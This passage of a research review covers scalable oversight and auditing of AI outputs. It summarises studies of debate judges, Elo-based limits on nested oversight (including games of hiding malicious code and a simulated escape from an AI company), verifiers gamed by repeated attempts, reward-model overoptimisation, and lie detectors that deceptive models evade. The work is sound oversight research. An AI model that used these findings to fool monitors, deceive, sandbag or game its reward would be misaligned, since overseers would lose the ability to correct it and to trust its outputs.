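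| Surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 82% | 85% |

\* The o3 model, given both the correct and the flawed solution.

Models that gave the right verdict could not always find the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o judged answers about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini but was clearly worse at identifying what was wrong. The verdict scores also need careful interpretation. Half of the science solutions were correct, so a judge that approved all of them would have an F1 of 0.667, not far below the best model's 0.799.

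The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model found the flaw in 40% of them, and the experts in 26%. So when a critic rejects a faulty program for a false reason, both people and models will usually miss the error in its reasoning. The experts' low score may also mean that they disagreed about what the flaw was.

On the medical questions, the best of eight models did far better than the single clinician used for comparison. However, several clinicians had supplied the reference labels, and a panel might have scored higher than one person. Picking the best model after the fact also favours the models. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The wide variation in scores between models on several tasks is more useful for testing oversight. Researchers can use a weak model such as Llama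 3.3 70B as the judge, a better one as the system under supervision, and the experts' notes as the ground truth.

Recchia and colleagues warn that inserted errors may not resemble those of a model trying to deceive, and that the model comparing explanations may have favoured certain styles. With notes on the actual errors, researchers could at least check whether the flaw cited in a winning debate argument was real or merely convincing.

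### Oversight as the gap grows

The purpose of scalable oversight is to keep working as models improve, so researchers also want to know how quickly it fails as the overseer falls behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat it. They gave each model a rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is $E_G$ and its opponent's is $E_H$, the overseer wins with probability

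$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. Each model also has a general rating, based on how often people preferred its answers on a public website. How much a higher general rating helps depends on the game. In debate, models with higher general ratings were better judges but were no more successful as debaters. In a game about hiding malicious code in programs, a higher general rating helped attackers more than overseers. The stronger attackers' code worked more often but was no harder to detect.

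The paper also studies *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one. Suppose the final model is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, each of those points is worth one point in the game, and the rules give overseers a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability. A single step has a 50% chance of success because the advantage cancels the gap. With two steps of 200 points, each step has a 76% chance of success, so the overall chance is 58%. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 52% because there are more chances to fail. Without the overseers' advantage, one step would be best, but its chance of success would be only 9%.

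Engels and colleagues used the measured ratings and the best number of steps to estimate the chance that oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap in general capability. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of finding a hidden killer, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. Debate's higher figure is misleading because a judge that guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

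These estimates may not apply directly to real oversight, because the games are simple and the models acted as opponents only when prompted to. The calculation for nested oversight also treats the steps as independent. If each overseer passed its blind spots on to the next, a failure at one step would make failures at later steps more likely.

The 2026 experiments suggest that a large gap between a judge and the model it judges can be manageable if the judge can check what a critic points out. When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the author learned to fool it sooner, but adding a round in which the author answered the critic made up for this. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judge with the largest gap, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 13% of the puzzles alone, compared with 63% for the model it judged. It still gained 14 points from debate, while two judges with much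 smaller gaps gained nothing.

### Specialised oversight models

Another proposal is to train models specifically for oversight. If people wait for general-purpose assistants to become good enough at oversight, the systems that need overseeing will have improved too. A specialised model could be better at oversight without being more capable overall, if there is enough training data.

Advocates of training models for oversight argue that the training data is easy to produce, because many oversight findings are hard to make but easy to verify. Finding a request that causes a coding assistant to insert malware may take a long search, but a program or another model can then confirm the result. That confirmation serves as the reward for training a model to search. Models can also be trained to describe what activates a particular unit inside a neural network. A second model uses the description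 to predict when the unit will be active, and the researchers compare the predictions with its real activity. A model with 8 billion parameters trained this way wrote better descriptions than the much larger GPT-4.

A natural way to test the proposal is to have people use the oversight model and then answer questions about how the supervised system behaves. Better oversight should lead to more accurate answers, but to measure this, the experimenters must again know the correct answers.

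Some findings are themselves hard to verify. For example, when a model does poor work on safety research, even experts may be unable to tell whether it did so deliberately. Supporters hope to break such findings down into simpler ones that people can verify. But someone would still have to know which part to check, which is also the problem with dividing long arguments into parts.

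## Distribution shift and selection against the auditor

An auditor learns from past outputs, but the outputs it later judges may differ from them, which researchers call *distribution shift*. An auditor can then fail in several ways, and each needs a different repair.

### Four changes that can break an auditor

The most obvious change is a *new kind of input*. The shop starts selling furniture, and customers write about missing screws and sofas that won't fit through the door. The base model may misfile a steady 20% of these messages, but the auditor has no track record on them.

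The *error rate* can change without any new kind of message. Take the base model that marks messages as urgent or not urgent. Before Christmas, urgent messages become about twice as common, although they read much as they always have. Among the outputs marked "not urgent", the share of errors rises from 5% to 10%. The auditor still ranks these outputs well, because right and wrong ones look as they did before, but its probabilities are too low. If the shop knows the new error rate, it can correct them by multiplying the odds of an error by

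$$\frac{10/90}{5/95} \approx 2.1.$$

A score of 0.20 then becomes 0.35.

The *standard of correctness* can also change. The clerk filed "It still hasn't come, cancel it" under refund. If the shop decides in April that such messages belong under delivery, an output that was wrong in March becomes right, though the messages and outputs look the same as before. A real case comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and HumanEval+, which adds further tests to them. Iyengar (2026) found in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that 31% of GPT-4o's programs that fail the extended tests pass the original ones, averaged over tasks. An auditor trained on results from the original tests would have learned to accept such programs.

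Finally, the developer may *update the base model*. Suppose the old model struggled with long messages, while the new one reads those well but takes sarcasm literally. The auditor will keep flagging long messages and let the sarcastic ones through.

### Reweighting old labels

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the old labels are still useful. *Importance weighting* counts each old case more or less heavily depending on how much more or less common its kind has become. Let $p(x)$ be the frequency of input $x$ in the record and $q(x)$ its frequency in use. The weight is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, and the error rate in use is

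$$\mathbb{E}_q[e] = \mathbb{E}_p[w(x)\,e],$$

because the weight cancels the old frequency and puts the new one in its place. To train an auditor for the new mix, a developer multiplies each case's loss by the same weight.

Suppose the shop has 1,000 labelled messages, and furniture now accounts for half of all new ones.

| Messages | Labelled cases | Errors | Share of record | Share in use | Weight |
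|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small goods | 900 | 18 (2%) | 90% | 50% | 0.56 |
| Furniture | 100 | 20 (20%) | 10% | 50% | 5 |

The record has an error rate of 3.8%. After weighting, 18 of the errors count as 10 and the other 20 count as 100, which gives an estimated error rate of 11% for the new mix.

Finding the weights requires no labels for the new messages. A developer can train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a message a probability $s$ of being new, that message's weight is $s/(1-s)$.

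The estimate is less precise than one from 1,000 equally weighted labels, because the 100 furniture labels carry half the total weight. A common approximation for the effective number of labels is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which is 360 here. If the record had only 10 furniture messages, it would be about 40. If it had none, calculating the furniture weight would require dividing by zero, and the old labels would contain no information about furniture.

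Importance weighting also assumes that the error rate for each kind of message stays the same. If the new furniture is harder to describe and the base model now misfiles 40% of messages about it, the true overall error rate is 21%, but the weighted estimate is still 11%.

### Why unlabelled outputs are not enough

No method can certify accuracy without some assumption of this kind. The urgent/not urgent model could face two situations with identical messages, outputs and auditor scores, where every output is right in the first, but the right answers are reversed in the second, so every output is wrong. A method that uses only the old record and the new unlabelled outputs receives the same data in both situations, so it must give the same estimate. An estimate of 90% would be off by 10 points in the first situation and by 90 in the second. An estimate of 50% would be off by 50 points in both,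 and no method can guarantee a smaller error. An interval certain to contain the true accuracy would have to run from 0 to 100%.

Real changes are rarely so perverse, but any estimate made without new labels is still only as reliable as the assumption behind it. Unlabelled messages can show that the inputs have changed, but they can't confirm that the assumption still holds.

One response is to attach a *prediction interval* to each estimate of accuracy, as Elder, Arnold and colleagues (2021) do in *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance*. A user might get an estimate of 85% with a likely range of 78% to 92%. The researchers trained a separate model of this uncertainty using transfer learning, which applies what a model has learned in one setting to another. It did substantially better than competing methods across a wide range of changes in the data. A wide interval warns the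 user that new labels are needed. But the uncertainty model also learns from past changes, so its intervals could be too narrow after a change unlike any of those.

### What fresh labels buy

Labelling a random sample of all new outputs, not just the flagged ones, removes the need for such assumptions. If the true error rate is 10%, 100 labels give an estimate with a margin of about 6 points, so the shop couldn't reliably tell that the rate had risen from 5%. With 400 labels, the margin is about 3 points, which is small enough to detect that rise. Measuring the auditor's recall takes more labels, because only about 40 of those 400 outputs would be wrong. If the auditor flagged 32 of them, its estimated recall would be 80%, with a margin of about 12 points.

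A small set of fresh labels can also recalibrate an auditor, as it did for Xiao and colleagues' correctness model. An auditor that no longer reliably ranks correct outputs above incorrect ones needs retraining, which usually takes many more labels.

### Transfer to new tasks

Researchers have tested detectors that use hidden states on new tasks more thoroughly than other auditors. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to detect errors made by four language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and film reviews. The probes worked best on hidden states from the words that contain the answer, rather than from the end of the response. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, these probes had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the best scores based on the model's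 output probabilities.

The researchers then tested each probe on datasets it had not been trained on. Most results were above chance, which might suggest that the model has a general internal signal of truth. But the probes rarely did better than the output probabilities, which need no training. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills, such as two collections of factual questions.

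Even this comparison overstates how well the probes would work in practice. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7 because a reversed signal is still informative, but a user with no labels for the new task wouldn't know to reverse it. They also probed the layer and word position that worked best on the target dataset, which can't be identified without labels either.

Other studies differ on how bad the problem is. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes did not transfer between tasks. It suggested that the probes might have learned quirks of each dataset, in which case training on many tasks could help, or that there might be no common signal. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both elaborate detectors and simple probes performed close to random outside their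 training data.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) is more encouraging. Its detector uses hidden states' responses to a perturbation. The researchers trained it on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to DROP, a reading-comprehension test. The AUROC was 0.85 for a Mistral model and between 0.71 and 0.73 for a Qwen model. These figures are well above chance, but so were many of Orgad and colleagues' results before they subtracted the performance achievable from output probabilities.

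Verifiers that score whole answers also vary in accuracy between datasets. Iyengar compared ways of choosing among 4 to 64 candidate answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, choosing by a score that combines many weak verifiers gave a correct answer 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same method gave a correct answer only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

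### Transfer to new base models

Auditors seem to generalize better to a new base model than to a new task. Xiao and colleagues found the same for correctness models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's text also detected invented details in text from other models. Probes trained on larger models consistently did best.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector that uses the hidden states of a separate *observer* model instead of the base model's. The observer reads the text, and a probe is applied to its hidden states. A developer can then change the base model without losing access to the signal, but the probe only works with one observer, one layer and one numeric precision. To switch observers, the developer has to extract the hidden states again, which takes under an hour on one graphics processor, and fit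 a new probe.

An auditor's old threshold may not suit a new model, even if the auditor still ranks outputs well. Iyengar applied fixed thresholds to the scores of 19 reward models. For 16 of them, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter version. Iyengar then adjusted the thresholds so that 90% of each Llama model's correct answers passed, and the number of reward models showing this pattern fell to 9, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had received higher scores overall. This adjustment requires a labelled sample of the new model's answers.

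### Repeated attempts against an imperfect verifier

The changes described so far come from outside the audit, but an auditor can also cause a shift. If a system keeps generating answers until one passes, every wrong answer the auditor catches gives the system another chance to produce one the auditor misses.

Suppose a verifier passes 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If one attempt in ten is right, right answers that pass make up 9% of all attempts and wrong answers that pass make up 4.5%, so 67% of the accepted answers are right. If only one attempt in a hundred is right, the shares are 0.9% and 4.95%, and only 15% of the accepted answers are right. In general, if an attempt is right with probability $p$ and the verifier passes a share $\tau$ of right answers and $\phi$ of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

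$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + \phi(1-p)}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. After fifty rejections, the next attempt at the same question is no more likely to be right than the first. More attempts therefore raise the chance that some answer is accepted, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

Iyengar also derives the chance of submitting a right answer within $N$ attempts. If $s$ is the share of attempts that pass, the denominator above, this chance is

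$$\frac{\tau p}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big).$$

The table applies this to the two questions.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Attempts allowed | At least one attempt right | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 9% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 65% | 51% | 26% |
| 10% | 100 | over 99.9% | 67% | 33% |
| 1% | 1 | 1% | 0.9% | 5% |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | 7% | 38% |
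| 1% | 100 | 63% | 15% | 84% |

On the harder question, additional attempts mostly turn non-answers into wrong answers.

Most question sets mix easy and hard questions, so the answers accepted after many attempts are the least reliable. Suppose half the questions are like the easier one in the table and half are like the harder one. On the first attempt, 51% of accepted answers are right. By the 51st attempt, the system has already found an answer for nearly all the easier questions, and only 17% of newly accepted answers are right.

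Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in programs. They used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the extended tests as the reference. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so a larger share of accepted programs were wrong when more attempts were allowed. This share rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and gradually for some other models.

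The researchers then assigned a reward of 1 to each correct program and a penalty of $c$ to each wrong one, and treated computation as free. Submitting an accepted program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds $c/(1+c)$, which is 80% for a penalty of 4. At that penalty, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for each of four models. At a high enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks.

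A weak model therefore can't always catch up with a strong one by making more attempts. If a strong model is right on 90% of its single attempts and only 85% of a weak model's accepted programs are right, more attempts won't close the gap. Stroebl and colleagues found several such pairs among older models, but the argument applies to any verifier that sometimes passes wrong answers.

They also found that a weaker model's accepted programs were more often wrong. This and Iyengar's results can both be true, although Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model can make few errors that are each hard to catch. For example, suppose all correct programs pass. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If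 a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

An answer that passes a verifier only after many failed attempts deserves suspicion. If the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers and only one in ten attempts at a question passes, up to half of those passes could be wrong. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts regraded mathematical answers that had passed a verifier. The share of false passes rose with the number of attempts a question had needed, and language-model judges underestimated that share. When developers train a model on its own accepted answers, the labels for the hardest questions are therefore likely to be the least reliable.

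Iyengar also tested whether more checks help by comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine calls. On MATH-500, the majority accepted slightly more right answers (95.5% versus 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% versus 50.7%), so the extra calls had practically no benefit. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight available judges made the same mistake. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and the system's accuracy rose by 3.3 points with 16 candidates and 4.8 with 64.

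The best threshold also depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent solved 32.5% of problems with a single attempt. Accepting only repairs that a verifier scored above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the system had no other attempt to replace the correct repairs it rejected. With four or more attempts, a stricter threshold worked better. Iyengar recommends choosing such settings from a small labelled pilot. Doing so came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in every setting, while every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one.

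### Choosing the highest score

A system can generate a fixed number of candidate answers and submit the one with the highest score, rather than the first one that passes. Accuracy can then fall as the number of candidates grows. When Cobbe and colleagues used their verifier in 2021 to choose among a 6-billion-parameter model's solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy rose up to 400 candidates and then declined. They suggested that a long search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates very highly.

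An invented verifier shows how this can happen. One attempt in ten is right, and the scores fall into three bands.

| Score | Attempts per 10,000 | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| High | 600 | 498 | 83% |
| Low | 9,390 | 500 | 5% |

With 10 candidates, the best score is often low, and the chosen answer is right 41% of the time. With 100, the best score is usually high, and accuracy rises to 77%. With 1,000, an answer in the top band appears more often than not, and accuracy falls to 43%. With 10,000, it falls to 20%. The verifier's mistakes in the top band affect only one attempt in a thousand, so an ordinary test set would hardly reveal them.

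Cobbe and colleagues reduced the problem by taking a vote on the final answer among several of the highest-scoring solutions, so that one outlier score matters less. This worked best with the top three to five solutions out of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 out of 3,200.

### Training against a reward model

Training a model to earn high scores goes further than choosing among its answers, because it changes the model so that high-scoring answers become common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this affects true quality, using a large reward model as the *gold* standard because human judgements would have cost too much. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

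They measured the amount of optimisation as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) expresses how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. Choosing the best of $n$ answers gives $\mathrm{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. The gold score followed a different curve for each way of optimising:

$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{reinforcement learning}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

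The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the gold score for best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, or about 147 candidates. At about 22,000 candidates, a quarter of the peak gain is lost. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell, so tracking only the proxy would not have revealed the decline.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-$n$ curve using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it still fit when they checked it at up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly improved on chance. Penalising the model for moving away from its original answers had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

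Random noise in the proxy isn't enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of the gold score and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy then has an expected gold score 2 points above average. The expected gain is half the gain in the proxy score, but it never turns into a loss. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy fails in other ways.

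Later work extended the law. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much depends on the amount of data. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the limit on KL, the achievable gain grows roughly as

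$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It implies that optimising far beyond $K \approx \log M$ brings no further gain and risks a loss. It also implies that increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

The theory assumes that developers choose the comparisons without information about which answers are good. Labels for the answers that an optimised model produces could be more useful. In a small experiment, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) compared a program verifier that stayed fixed with one that received such labels. In each of ten rounds, the verifier picked 32 of 512 programs, and the researchers ran them to measure their true scores. Adding these results to the verifier's training data roughly doubled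 the true score of its top choices, from 0.154 to 0.306. With the fixed verifier, the true score fell to 0.125.

An auditor can't supply these labels itself. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) describes an image generator trained against a frozen judge. As the generator changed, the judge agreed less and less with an external panel. At the end of each training round, the researchers updated the judge on new images with its own labels. Agreement recovered briefly after each update, but the peak rank correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

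*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, likewise warns that a verifier's published calibration stops holding once developers train against it. It recommends scoring the trained system twice, with the training verifier and with a panel of verifiers not used in training. A system that has only learned to satisfy the training verifier will score well with that verifier and badly with the panel. Good scores from both are weaker evidence, because the panel may miss the same errors as the training verifier.

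### Lie detectors in preference labelling

A June 2026 study by Hollinsworth and colleagues examines an auditor's effect on training together with the problem of unfamiliar data. Developers often train language models on records of which of two responses people prefer. If a cheap labeller prefers plausible lies, the model learns to lie. In *SOLiD*, a method that Cundy and Gleave introduced in 2025, a lie detector sends suspicious responses to an expensive labeller and the rest to the cheap one. The detector is a linear probe on the model's hidden states.

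The researchers simulated both labellers. Given a truthful response and a lie, the cheap labeller chose an undetected lie about 73% of the time, while the expensive one chose a detected lie about 12% of the time. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against that reward model. The detector never supplied the reward, which reduces the pressure on the language model to change in ways that make its lies harder to detect.

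With the detector set to catch 99% of the lies in the training data, the share of the trained model's responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was robust only when the detector caught at least 80% of lies. The 99% applies to prepared responses, while the 34% and 14% apply to what the models write after training, with a separate detection threshold. Training favours undetected lies because the cheap labeller prefers them.

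The main weakness Hollinsworth and colleagues name is sensitivity to distribution shift. At a detection rate of 90%, a detector trained on the same kind of data as the language model flagged 0.3% of honest responses from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen. On 10,000 honest Qwen responses, false alarms would rise from 190 to at least 4,300, and the expensive labeller would have to check them all. At high detection rates, a detector trained on prepared text flagged more than half of the honest responses that an 8-billion-parameter model wrote itself. The researchers advise developers to match the detector's training data to its use before investing in larger models.

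A variant of the method drops the expensive labeller and rejects every flagged response. In the paper, this worked about as well as the full method, even in a test where the detector flagged up to half of the honest responses. The researchers are more cautious in their own summary, where they warn that the result depends on a low false-alarm rate.

The test data also made detection easier than it might be in practice, because every lie could be recognised from the conversation. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a harder test of four lie detectors. On 31 models whose prompts gave them instructions or incentives to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to deceive, every detector that relied on internal activity or output probabilities did much worse.
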